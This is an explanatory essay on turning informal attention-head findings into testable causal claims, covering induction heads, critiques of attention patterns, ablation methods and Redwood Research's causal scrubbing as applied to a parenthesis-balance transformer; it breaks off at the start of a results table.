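# Turning informal interpretability findings into testable causal claims, and what readable explanations cost in accuracy

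## What is an informal finding about an attention head, and why is it hard to test?

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Training sets the network's parameters, often billions of numbers, without any record of what each one is for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. The second step tends to yield short sentences in ordinary language, such as "this attention head attends to the previous token" or "this head tracks how deeply the brackets nest". An informal hypothesis like this suggests predictions but is too loose to determine how it should be tested.

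### The parts of a transformer

The networks discussed here are transformers, the design used in most current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words (in a toy model, single brackets). It turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers. The model then uses the final layer's vector at each position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

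Researchers usually score those probabilities by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer. The loss is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9, about 0.7 for 0.5, and about 4.6 for 0.01, so a few confident mistakes can dominate an average.

Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network), which works on one position at a time. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes both as adding to the residual stream, a vector at each position that at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can remove or replace one head's contribution without changing the other terms already in it. The purpose is to change the input that later components receive.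 Heads are named by layer and number, both counted from zero, so head 2.1 is head 1 of layer 2.

An attention head computes a query vector at each position *i* and a key vector at each position *j*, takes the dot product of the two as a score, and turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The resulting matrix *A* is the attention pattern, whose entry *A*ᵢⱼ is the weight with which position *i* draws on position *j*. In a model that generates text from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The head also computes a value vector *v*ⱼ at each position, forms the weighted average *r*ᵢ = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ, multiplies it by a fixed output matrix, and adds the product to the residual stream at *i*. Elhage and colleagues stress that the attention pattern determines where information comes from, and that the value and output matrices separately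 determine what information is moved.

A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that together carry out some recognisable piece of the computation.

### How heads get their names

To name attention heads, researchers often start by running some sentences through the model, drawing each head's attention pattern as a grid with darker squares for larger weights, and looking for a shape. In a previous-token head, the dark squares form a stripe right beside the diagonal, because every position attends mostly to the one before it. In an induction head, the grid looks unremarkable until the text repeats itself. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the second "cat" attends to "sat", the token that followed "cat" last time, and the head makes "sat" more probable as the next token. This rule is usually written as "after A B … A, predict B".

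*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains how the two roles form a circuit. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about A into the position of B. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer can then find the position that carries information about the earlier A and copy B from it. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), one layer isn't enough because B and the second A start out with no information in common, so an earlier layer has to write A into B's position first.

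Olsson and colleagues concede that their group had earlier been "a bit vague" about the definition of an induction head. They had found several behaviours that tended to occur together and named the heads that showed them. Their new definition requires two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the score of the token it attends to (copying).

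Even this definition is open to interpretation. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) drops the copying half and identifies induction heads by attention alone. The procedure takes 50 random tokens, repeats them four times, and averages the attention from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier copies. In Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, about 3% of heads score 0.3 or more and a few reach 0.98. Roughly speaking, a head that scores 0.3 sends most of its attention to tokens other than the ones the label implies. Induction heads also differ in what they copy. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) separates heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words, a distinction missing from the original label.

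### What one sentence leaves open

Take the simplest label, "this head attends to the previous token".

The finding does not specify the inputs on which it holds. Someone saw the stripe on ordinary English sentences, and it may fade on computer code or after a full stop. The first position has no previous token, yet its attention weights must still add up to one. Sharkey and colleagues add that heads can be polysemantic, meaning that one head does unrelated jobs on different inputs, so a small sample can easily show one job and not the other.

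The finding also leaves open how exclusively the head attends to the previous token. If the previous token gets half of the weight and the other half spreads evenly over a hundred earlier positions, each of those positions gets only 0.005 and its square looks blank on the grid. A reader would correctly see the stripe but miss the other half of the weight.

The label also doesn't specify what the head copies from the previous position, or whether any later component uses it. A head can write something into the residual stream that no later component reads.

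The worst gap is that the sentence doesn't specify what evidence would count against it. Morcos and Leavitt treat this as the field's main weakness in a 2020 workshop paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, and show how to fix it using a claim about single neurons. They begin with the claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of what a network does, which no result could refute because "foundation" has no fixed meaning. A second version predicts that such neurons exist, which could turn out to be false, but finding them proves little. The third predicts that accuracy will drop when a researcher disables them. The strongest version predicts that the drop will grow with a neuron's selectivity, and only on inputs that contain the feature. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on combinations of neurons, which makes a different prediction.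 Most labels for attention heads, when first proposed, are about as strong as the second version, because they show only that someone looked for such a head and found one.

### Why a tidy pattern is weak evidence about causes

An attention pattern is a real step in a model's computation, but it may not be the reason for the output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the evidence. Jain and Wallace (2019) found that very different attention weights could give the same predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019) found that removing the tokens with the most attention often changed little, while removing tokens with low attention sometimes ruined the result. The review also uses Wiegreffe and Pinter's distinction between plausible explanations, which make sense to people, and faithful ones, which reflect what actually drives the model. A clean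 stripe on an attention grid is strong evidence that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful.

A head's output at one position is a weighted sum of value vectors, which often have only 64 or 128 dimensions. If the text runs to 200 tokens and the vectors have 64 dimensions, many different sets of 200 positive weights that add up to one give exactly the same sum. Two different attention grids can therefore produce the same output.

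Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, accept the algebra but dispute the conclusion drawn from it. They project out the part of the attention weights that cannot affect the output. When they did this to pairs of patterns that earlier critics had built to give equal predictions, what remained of each pair matched to within numerical precision, and substituting a different remainder changed the predictions. They also note that the early critical studies did not use full transformers. Their correction seems fair, since attention does causally affect predictions in tasks that need context. But it is little help to someone reading a raw attention grid, which shows both parts of the weights together.

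### Brackets: many patterns for one task

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the strongest warning, in a setting simple enough for proofs. The study trained transformers to predict the next bracket in strings from Dyck languages, which consist of correctly balanced brackets of several types. For example, "[()]" is correctly balanced, but "([)]" is not. The textbook method keeps a stack, adding each opening bracket and removing it when its partner arrives, so a reader would expect attention to fall on the last bracket still open. Earlier researchers had reported such stack-like patterns.

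The theoretical argument concerns two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. At the end of a string, one matched pair of brackets contributes *u* to the second layer's attention sum, and everything else contributes *v*. Inserting β copies of that pair earlier in the string makes the sum *v* + β*u*, which the model rescales to a standard length. The added pairs don't change which bracket must close next. But if *u* is not zero, a large β makes *v* negligible after rescaling, and *v* contains the information about the open bracket. A model that predicts optimally at every length must therefore have *u* equal to zero, which means the two halves of a matched pair cancel. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition, and prove that for a suitable construction it is sufficient as well as necessary.

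The condition barely constrains how the attention pattern looks. Uniform attention meets it if the value vectors of an opening bracket and its partner point in opposite directions and cancel when weighted equally. Such a model solves the task with a flat grey attention grid, because the value vectors and the MLP do the computation instead. Trained models with attention fixed to be uniform exceeded 99% accuracy.

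Ordinary training does not seem to favour the readable solution either. In the main experiments, models with two layers and one head per layer were trained on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, and all reached at least 97% accuracy on strings of the same kind. Most of their attention patterns were not stack-like, and the patterns differed from one random starting point to the next. Over 40 starts, the average squared difference between two models' patterns on one test string was about 2.2, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. This variation depended on the set-up, and the figure fell to 0.24 when the first layer was restricted as in the theory and one particular embedding was used.

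Those results concern patterns that nobody could read. The examples of readable but misleading patterns are in an appendix that Wen and colleagues call preliminary, and they come from a different task, in which the model copies its bracket string to the output. In a four-layer model with over 96% accuracy, one layer attended to particular brackets and another to closing brackets. These patterns are easy to label, but they had nothing to do with copying, which the model can do through the residual stream without any attention. One could object that this case is too easy because the task hardly needs the heads, but a head's attention grid doesn't show whether the model is using that head.

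Wen and colleagues study small models on artificial strings, and their theorems show which solutions exist but not which ones a large language model will learn. Their criticism is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. It applies to "myopic" methods, which inspect one component in isolation, and they say their results do not contradict work on circuits, which traces how components of a particular model act together.

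### From looking to intervening

Researchers usually test an informal finding by ablation, which means replacing a component's output and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a dataset. Resampling ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input from the dataset. Causal scrubbing, a test from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is based on resampling ablation.

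Ablating a head gives causal evidence, but the result can depend on the rest of the model. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) scaled the output of every head in four Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters by a fitted value between 0 and 1. They repeated the fit, which favoured turning heads off, from ten random starts. On syntax tasks, between 68% and 73% of heads helped in at least one run, but at most 1.5% helped in every run. On mathematics, 18% to 38% helped in every run. Nam and colleagues interpret the variation between runs as a sign that the models contain several overlapping circuits for the same task, so whether a head matters depends on which other heads are active. If ablating a head changes nothing, it may therefore only mean that another head compensated for the loss.

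A more basic difficulty is that removing a head shows whether it matters, not whether the description of it is right. If the loss jumps when someone disables a previous-token head, the cause could be the loss of attention to the previous token, or of the half of the attention that went elsewhere. To test the description, a researcher has to work out which changes to the model should be harmless if it is right, make only those changes, and see whether the behaviour survives. An informal description therefore has to be rewritten so that it specifies those changes in advance. If the behaviour survives only in part, the researcher also has to measure how much accuracy the description loses by being short enough to read.

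## How is an informal claim turned into a hypothesis that can fail?

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) derives the test from the claim. Until then, researchers had designed ablations by hand for each finding, and readers had to judge whether those ablations were the right ones. Redwood wanted something closer to property-based testing in software, where an engineer writes a rule that a program should obey and a tool generates cases that might break it. In causal scrubbing, the researcher writes down which parts of the model compute which features. An algorithm then finds the activation swaps that should preserve the model's behaviour if the account is right, makes a random selection of those swaps simultaneously, and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

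### Writing the claim down

The researcher first chooses a dataset *D* and a function *f* that assigns a number to each item. The behaviour to explain is the average of *f* over the dataset, written E[*f*(*x*)]. Usually each item *x* contains an input and its correct label, and *f* runs the model on the input and computes the loss against the label. In that case, the researcher is asking why the model's average loss is as low as it is.

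The dataset defines the inputs on which the claim should hold. To study induction, for example, a researcher can collect texts that contain the tokens A B, end in a second A, and have B as the correct next token. The function can measure something other than a loss. For a neuron that detects curves in images, it could measure how the neuron's activation varies with the angle of the curve.

A formal hypothesis has three parts, *h* = (*G*, *I*, *c*). *G* is a graph of the model's computation, in which each node is a step and each edge passes one step's result to a later step. The researcher decides how finely to divide the model, so a node may be one neuron, one head or several layers, but *G* must give exactly the same value as *f* on every input. *I* is the interpretation, a simpler graph whose nodes are features a person can understand, such as "the first number exceeds 3".

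The mapping *c* assigns each node of *I* to a different node of *G*, and wherever *I* has an edge, *G* must have an edge between the corresponding nodes (this makes *c* an injective graph homomorphism). Both graphs have one input node and one output node, and *c* maps input to input and output to output. The interpretation therefore picks out a set of paths through the model, and the researcher claims that any node of *G* outside those paths is unimportant for this behaviour.

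A researcher can claim that a head computes "the first number exceeds 3" without knowing how the activation encodes "true", because the mapping doesn't include a formula for turning a feature's value into an activation. The test relies only on a weaker consequence of the claim, that any two inputs with the same value of the feature are interchangeable at that node. Redwood Research considers this enough for a meaningful test, though not enough to rule out every wrong hypothesis.

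The interpretation doesn't have to solve the task perfectly. If it gives the wrong answer on some inputs, the hypothesis predicts that the model will get those inputs wrong too.

### A worked example

Redwood illustrates the method with a small model whose input is three numbers and a label, True or False. Nodes A, B and C each read all three numbers, node D reads A, B and C, and the output node computes the log loss from D and the label. Under the hypothesis, A computes whether the first number exceeds 3, B computes whether the second number does, and D computes whether at least one of those is true. The hypothesis also says that C and the third number are unimportant.

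The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) are both labelled True. The first number exceeds 3 in both, so the two inputs are equivalent at A. If a researcher runs the model on (5, 6, 7) but replaces A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), the output should hardly change. The same is true of D, because the OR is true on both inputs, but not of B, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not.

The hypothesis also permits swapping anything unimportant. A should need only the first number, so the second and third numbers that A reads can come from any other item in the dataset. B can likewise read first and third numbers from elsewhere in the dataset, and C can run on an unrelated input. These swaps can all happen in the same run, each with a different source.

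The hypothesis would fail if the model actually added the first two numbers and answered True when the sum was above 7. On the two inputs above, the sums are 11 and 8, so the model would answer True both times, as the OR rule does, and comparing outputs would not reveal the difference. Running the model on (8, 0, 4) with A's activation taken from (5, 6, 7) would reveal it. D would receive a 5 and a 0, which sum to only 5, and the answer would flip to False. The hypothesis implies that this swap is harmless, so the resulting jump in loss would be evidence against it.

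### From a graph to a tree

These swaps are difficult in practice because one value often feeds several later nodes. The second number goes into both A and B but should affect only B. Replacing it everywhere would damage B and make a correct hypothesis look wrong.

Redwood gets around this by copying the graph into a tree, in which every path from input to output starts from its own copy of the input. The tree computes exactly what the model computes when all the copies hold the same input, but a researcher can also use different inputs to change what reaches A and leave B alone. To swap a node's activation, the researcher replaces every copy of the input upstream of that node. The tree can get large even for a toy model. Testing Redwood's most detailed hypothesis about its parenthesis checker, a three-layer transformer, uses up to 51 different inputs at once.

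The algorithm doesn't build the tree explicitly. It works backwards from the output, one path at a time:

1. Draw a random reference input from the dataset and keep its label for computing the loss.
2. For each important node that feeds the current one, draw a new input at random from those that agree with the reference on that node's feature. Treat the new input as the reference for that branch, and repeat this step further back until the branch reaches the input.
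3. For the unimportant nodes that feed the current one, draw one random input with no restriction and use their activations on it.
4. Once a node has everything it reads, run the model's own computation for that node and pass the result forward.

Suppose the reference input in the example is (5, 6, 7). The OR is true, so the algorithm draws another input on which it is true, such as (8, 0, 4), for D's branch. For A, it draws an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number exceeds 3, such as (4, 1, 9). For B, it draws one whose second number does not exceed 3, such as (2, 3, 5). For C, it can draw any input. D then combines activations from three unrelated inputs, and the model never runs on the reference. If the hypothesis is right, D should still be True.

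The researcher averages *f* over many such runs to get the scrubbed expectation, then compares it with the ordinary average. In a comment on the post, one author later guessed that a simpler method would not have been enough, because he saw no way to get a single number for a whole explanation without making all the swaps at once.

In step 3, all the unimportant nodes that feed the same node share one random input. Without this rule, the result would depend on how the researcher drew *G*, for instance on whether an attention layer appeared as one node or as one node per head. A researcher can make the stronger claim that those nodes don't matter even in combination by sampling a separate input for each.

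Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, justify the random draws by proving that every node of the interpretation still receives its usual distribution of feature values. This holds because the input drawn for any node, taken on its own, follows the distribution of the dataset. The first reference follows that distribution by construction, and each later step preserves it, because drawing an item and then redrawing from the items that share some feature with it gives back the original distribution.

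They also prove that the scrubbed inputs are as random as possible (they have maximum entropy) among all the choices that keep those feature values intact. Imagine cutting across the tree just above a node. Let **x** be the values that enter the node, *y* the value that leaves it, and **z** everything else that crosses the cut. With *H* for entropy and *I*(**x**; **z** | *y*) for the information that **x** and **z** share once *y* is known,

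*H*(**x**, **z**) = *H*(**x**) + *H*(*y*, **z**) − *H*(*y*) − *I*(**x**; **z** | *y*).

The requirement on feature values determines *H*(**x**) and *H*(*y*), and we already know from the previous step of the argument, one step nearer the output, that *H*(*y*, **z**) is as large as it can be. The last term can never be negative, and here it is zero because the algorithm uses only *y* to draw the inputs behind **x**. The total is therefore at its maximum, which means that causal scrubbing destroys every correlation the researcher has not listed as important.

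### Why a bolder claim faces more tests

One can therefore think of a formal hypothesis as a rule that sorts swaps into harmless and possibly harmful. Redwood Research calls it an "intervention blacklist", since the algorithm may make any swap that the hypothesis does not rule out. A researcher who claims that a node depends only on one narrow feature is also claiming that many inputs are interchangeable at that node, and swapping any two of them could show that the claim is wrong.

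A good score means little without a count of the swaps the hypothesis allowed. If the interpretation has a single node for the entire model, with the correct label as its feature, the algorithm makes no internal swaps and the loss does not change. This hypothesis passes perfectly because it makes no claim about the model's internals. If the researcher instead claims that nothing in the model matters, the algorithm can exchange the model's answers between any two inputs, which has the same effect as shuffling the labels.

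The same procedure works for the label "this head attends to the previous token". In a study of a small language model, Chan and colleagues split this label into two claims. If the head attends one token back regardless of the text, its attention pattern can come from an unrelated text. If only the previous token's content matters, the value vectors at all other positions can come from the unrelated text too. Running these swaps will hurt performance if the head sends half its attention weight elsewhere and later layers use that half.

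Causal scrubbing makes these swaps only in the model. Researchers in a neighbouring tradition use interchange interventions, in which they also make the same swap in the explanation and check that the two outputs still agree. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory behind this tradition.

### Three ways to revise a hypothesis

Few hypotheses survive their first test intact. Chan and colleagues distinguish three ways of improving one, which affect the loss differently.

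A researcher can make the hypothesis more specific by saying more about how the model computes something. In the example, one might first claim only that D computes the OR, then add that A and B supply the two comparisons. The model's predicted answers stay the same, but activations can now be swapped in three places instead of one. Adding detail usually raises the scrubbed loss, because any error in the new details hurts the model's performance. In the parenthesis study, loss recovered (a score on which 100% means performance is unharmed) fell from 93% to 72% as the hypothesis became more detailed.

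Changing the hypothesis's features to match what the model computes makes it more accurate. If A actually responds to numbers above 4, replacing "exceeds 3" with "exceeds 4" changes which inputs count as interchangeable at A, and the loss should fall. The explanation stays the same length.

The researcher can also make the hypothesis more comprehensive by adding a path that the earlier version left out, or by putting tighter limits on the swaps at some node. For example, if C turns out to carry something useful, the researcher adds a node for C to the interpretation. This too should generally lower the loss, but the improvement is less impressive because it comes from the algorithm making fewer swaps.

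There is a trade-off between comprehensiveness and specificity. A researcher can always lower the loss by forbidding more swaps, up to the single-node hypothesis, which forbids every internal swap. A lower loss is therefore progress only if the hypothesis stays about as specific as before. Chan and colleagues say they prefer more specific explanations, other things being equal, but they give no formal measure of specificity to hold constant.

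### Testing an approximation

Most readable descriptions of a component are only roughly true. A head may attend mostly to the previous token, or almost evenly to a stretch of text. To test such a description without pretending that it is exact, researchers use a small algebraic trick. Let *a*(*x*) be the component's real activation on input *x*, and let *φ*(*x*) be the activation that the simple description predicts. Then

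*a*(*x*) = *φ*(*x*) + [*a*(*x*) − *φ*(*x*)].

The part in square brackets is the error term. This equation is true whatever *φ* is, even if the description is terrible, so the rewritten graph still computes exactly what the model computes. The researcher now claims that only *φ*(*x*) matters and lets the algorithm take the error term from a random input *x*′. Later nodes receive

*φ*(*x*) + [*a*(*x*′) − *φ*(*x*′)].

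If the description captures everything the model uses for the task, swapping the error term between inputs should not affect the loss. If the description omits something the model uses, that information is in the error term, so the swap destroys it and the loss rises. The increase measures how much the simplification worsens the model's performance. In the parenthesis study, *φ* is the output that head 0.0 would have if its attention were perfectly triangular, with each position attending evenly to itself and every later position.

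Chan and colleagues also give a case that one can check by hand. A model has to predict *y* = *αx*₁² + *βx*₂², where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1. It has only one neuron for the two variables, and its prediction is

(*γx*₁ + *δx*₂)² + *ε* = *γ*²*x*₁² + *δ*²*x*₂² + 2*γδx*₁*x*₂ + *ε*.

The task requires the two squared terms. The cross term 2*γδx*₁*x*₂ is interference, which arises because one neuron does two jobs. The hypothesis treats the squared terms as the description and the cross term as the error. Replacing the cross term with its value on a random input leaves the expected squared error unchanged, because the term averages zero and is uncorrelated with everything else in the prediction and the target. The researcher can conclude that the model leaves the interference uncorrected. If the model had been compensating for it elsewhere, the swap would have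 broken the compensation and raised the loss.

Researchers may rewrite the model as any graph that computes the same function, sensible or not. *Causal scrubbing*, the appendix to the original post, mentions two absurd cases. Researchers could replace the model with a lookup table of its own outputs or, if it never makes a mistake, replace the entire loss computation with the constant zero. Chan and colleagues call such rewrites one of the approach's biggest theoretical problems. The method only checks the interpretation that researchers propose, so it is up to them to propose one that describes a mechanism.

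### Why swap in real activations?

The interference example also shows why the method uses resampling ablation. Setting the cross term to zero would reduce the expected squared error by 4*γ*²*δ*², making the model look better than it is.

Redwood Research argues that saying a component doesn't matter is best understood to mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the task, although the model may still rely on their usual size and spread. Replacing them with activations from a random other input is a good test of this claim, because the replacements have all the typical properties of the component's output but no connection to the right answer. People rarely mean the stronger claim that the model doesn't use the output at all. That could be tested by replacing the activations with enormous numbers, which would ruin the performance of almost any model.

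Zero and mean ablation test something slightly different, namely how a modified model would behave without the component. One of three problems Chan and colleagues see with this is that a component's activations may form a ring or another shape with a hole in the middle, so that neither zero nor the average resembles anything later layers have received.

The effect of ablation on the loss can also be arbitrary. For example, a model that predicts a quantity might happen to give larger answers when an irrelevant component is set to its average activation. Mean ablation would then make the component look useful on data where the model already guesses too high, because the loss rises, and harmful on data where it guesses too low, because the loss falls.

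Their last objection is that setting a component to a constant removes variation that the rest of the model may respond to. They imagine a model trained with dropout, which randomly switches components off during training. The model normally relies on components M1 and M2, but has learned to use M3 when M2 is off. Zeroing M2 triggers this fallback, so performance holds up and M2 looks useless. With resampling, M2 stays active but sends the wrong information, so performance drops. They admit that the example is somewhat unrealistic, but the overlapping circuits that Nam and colleagues found in Llama models suggest that the general worry is plausible.

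I find this argument convincing when one component is swapped, but less so as more are swapped. Each activation in a scrubbed run comes from a real input, but a combination taken from dozens of inputs may never occur in the intact model, so resampling can produce unfamiliar states too. Chan and colleagues accept part of this objection. They want the scrubbed inputs to keep some of their usual correlations but are not sure which ones matter.

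### Loss recovered

To compare hypotheses, Redwood puts the scrubbed loss on a scale between two reference points:

loss recovered = 1 − (scrubbed loss − original loss) / (baseline loss − original loss).

A hypothesis scores 100% if scrubbing leaves the loss unchanged and 0% if scrubbing raises it to the baseline. If the original loss is 0.1, the baseline 2.1 and the scrubbed loss 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.4/2.0, or 80%. The score can go below 0% or above 100%, and Chan and colleagues say it is useful for comparison but means little as a fraction.

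The score depends heavily on the choice of baseline. For the parenthesis checker, the baseline is the loss after randomly shuffling the labels, which corresponds to the hypothesis that the model's answers are unrelated to its inputs. This loss is high because a confident model is often confidently wrong on shuffled labels. For example, if a yes/no classifier has a loss near 0 and shuffling raises it to 4, giving every answer a probability of one half would produce a loss of about 0.69 and a score of 83%, despite using no knowledge of the inputs. In the language-model study, the baseline is instead the loss when the induction heads run on unrelated text, so percentages from the two studies are not comparable.

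Chan and colleagues compare average losses rather than the full distribution of the model's outputs, because part of any model's behaviour is noise that nobody wants to explain. However, a scrubbed model can reach the same average loss by making different mistakes.

The formula also doesn't set a threshold for failure. *Causal scrubbing* can show that one hypothesis does more damage than another, but someone has to decide how much damage counts as failure. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* instead derives formal statistical tests that a proposed circuit either passes or fails.

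### What the method cannot express

Causal scrubbing swaps activations only between inputs with exactly the same feature value, which suits yes/no features but not continuous ones. If a component tracks a proportion, an input with a proportion of 0.50 should be a good substitute for one with 0.51, but the algorithm never makes that swap. Redwood Research acknowledges that it is inconsistent to require exact agreement for each swap and then accept hypotheses with imperfect scores. Its researchers experimented with a generalised version in which some swaps are more likely than others, but had not settled several conceptual questions, such as how to combine two hypotheses.

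The dataset also limits which hypotheses can be tested. Suppose a hypothesis depends on a particular first name appearing at positions 12, 45 and 317 of a text and a particular surname at three other positions. Probably only one text in a large web dataset fits. The algorithm can then only replace that text with itself, so the claim goes untested. Researchers can avoid this if they can generate new inputs with the right property. The test also cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset, because they permit exactly the same swaps.

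Finally, the algorithm can require a great deal of computation. It visits an important node once for every path that connects it to the output, and the number of paths multiplies with each layer. An interpretation with ten layers of ten nodes, where each node takes input from every node in the layer before, has about ten billion paths. Redwood confirmed in the comments that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation in the worst case, and said it had tried several times to fix this.

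## How well did the informal account of a parenthesis checker hold up?

The parenthesis checker is a small transformer trained to classify strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. In earlier, unpublished work, the Redwood team analyzed it by hand and described in words what its main heads do. Chan and colleagues then rewrote this description as a series of formal hypotheses, starting with the broadest claims and adding detail.

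### The model and its data

The model has three layers with two attention heads each. Every position can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones, unlike in a model that generates text. The input is a start marker at position 0, then up to 40 parentheses, then an end marker. The classifier uses only the residual stream at position 0, so attention heads must move information about the parentheses there for it to affect the answer.

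About 92% of the training data consisted of random strings with an even number of parentheses. Very few random strings are balanced, so the researchers added balanced strings to bring their share of this part to about 26%. The rest of the training data included strings of odd length and strings that other models had misclassified.

The experiments use only the random strings, on which the model has a loss of 0.0003 and an accuracy of 99.99%. The model does poorly on the tricky strings, which Chan and colleagues left out mainly for convenience, noting that it is easier to explain a behaviour the model actually has. Their results therefore explain why the model does well on random strings, and a different account might be necessary for harder ones.

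### The algorithm they expected to find

One can check whether a string of parentheses is balanced by tracking its nesting depth from right to left. The depth starts at 0, rises by one at each closing parenthesis and falls by one at each opening parenthesis. The string is balanced if the depth never drops below 0 and ends at 0. Going from left to right works equally well, but this model appears to work from the right, probably because its answer comes from the left end.

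The hypothesis uses proportions instead of depths. Let *p*ᵢ be the proportion of opening parentheses from position *i* to the end of the string. If that stretch contains *m* parentheses, the depth at *i* is *m*(1 − 2*p*ᵢ), so the depth is 0 when *p*ᵢ is 0.5 and negative when *p*ᵢ is larger. An attention head can also compute a proportion more naturally than a depth, because its output is a weighted average.

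The algorithm applies two tests:

- The count test passes if *p*₁ = 0.5, which means that the whole string has as many opening as closing parentheses.
- The horizon test passes if *p*ᵢ ≤ 0.5 at every position, which means that the depth never goes negative.

A string is balanced if it passes both. Here are the values for three strings of six parentheses:

| String | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | *p*₅ | *p*₆ | Count test | Horizon test |
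|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | pass | pass |
| `(())))` | 1/3 | 1/5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | fail | pass |
| `())(()` | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 | pass | fail |

The string `(())))` has too many closing parentheses, but its depth never goes negative when read from the right. The string `())(()` has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, but its last three include two opening and only one closing, so *p*₄ is too high.

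### Which part does what

The informal account assigns this algorithm to parts of the model in four steps:

1. At each position *i*, head 0.0 computes *p*ᵢ and writes it into the residual stream along a particular direction.
2. The MLPs in layers 0 and 1 turn the proportions into yes/no features. At position 1 they compute the result of the count test, and at every position they compute whether *p*ᵢ ≤ 0.5.
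3. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the result of the count test from position 1 to position 0.
4. Head 2.1 checks whether the horizon test passed at all positions and writes the result to position 0.

Before scrubbing anything, Chan and colleagues measured how heads 2.0 and 2.1 affect the model's output. They added a head's output on one string to the classifier's other inputs, taken from random other strings, and averaged the model's output. If the account were exactly right, head 2.0 would shift the output towards "balanced" whenever a string passes the count test, and head 2.1 would do so whenever it passes the horizon test.

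The plots only roughly agreed with the informal account. On balanced strings, both heads favoured "balanced", as expected. But on strings that failed only the horizon test, head 2.0 favoured "unbalanced" about half the time, although these strings pass the test it was thought to perform. Head 2.1 also sometimes favoured "balanced" on strings that failed both tests. The researchers therefore knew that the account was flawed or incomplete, but not how much this mattered.

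Training a probe, a simple classifier or regression, to read nesting depth from the model's activations would be an easier way to check the claim about head 0.0, but a probe can succeed even when the model does not use the information it finds. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to predict the next bracket in strings with 20 to 40 bracket types. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's depth estimates had a correlation of about 0.67 with the true depth, yet removing the directions the probe relied on did not reduce accuracy. Preventing closing brackets from attending to the bracket they had to match lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking attention to a random position lowered it by only 1.4 points.

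Depth matters less in their task than it does here, since choosing the type of the next closing bracket requires knowing which bracket is still open, not how many are. Further interventions also suggested that the depth directions do help compute the attention scores. In the parenthesis checker, the correct answer depends on depth, so the model almost certainly uses something like it. Experiments need to test which component supplies that information and which components use it.

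Head 2.1's attention pattern, which concentrates on positions where the horizon test fails, is also uncertain evidence of what the head contributes. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found similar patterns among 270 small transformers trained to classify strings of up to 40 parentheses. The patterns were a good predictor of what the whole model would do, as models with such heads usually rejected badly nested strings, even of a kind they had never seen in training. But when Li and colleagues ablated the heads, they found that some types had been suppressing this behaviour.

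### From sentences to swaps

To make the account testable, Redwood Research simplified the model to a graph of five separate computations. Because the residual stream is a sum, the contributions of heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 can each have a node, with one more node for everything else that reaches the classifier at position 0. The node for head 2.0 includes all the earlier computation that the head depends on, but excludes any influence it has through later components.

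In the interpretation, the feature for heads 1.0 and 2.0 is the count test, so the algorithm may replace either head's output with its output on any other string that has the same count test result. The feature for head 2.1 is the horizon test, so the algorithm may swap that head's output between any two strings with the same horizon test result. The lumped node corresponds to nothing in the interpretation, so the algorithm may take its output from any string.

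Suppose the reference string is `(()())`, which passes both tests. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 could run on `())(()`, which passes the count test, while head 2.1 runs on `(())))`, which passes the horizon test. The rest of the model could run on a string of closing parentheses. None of these strings is balanced, but under the informal account the model should still answer "balanced", because each of the three heads runs on a string that passes its own test.

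The researchers include the claim about head 0.0 only in experiment 2a, where they extend the hypothesis backwards from heads 1.0 and 2.0. None of the experiments described here gives the MLP step its own node. The hypothesis specifies where the information starts and ends up, and allows any route in between. Roughly half of the informal account is therefore untested at first, which is easy to miss in the diagrams.

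The results below come from 2,000 scrubbed runs per experiment, with inputs drawn from 100,000 strings. The "stricter count test" also requires the first parenthesis to be open.

| Experiment | Hypothesis | Loss (± standard error) | Loss recovered | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0a | The model's output encodes whether the string is balanced | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
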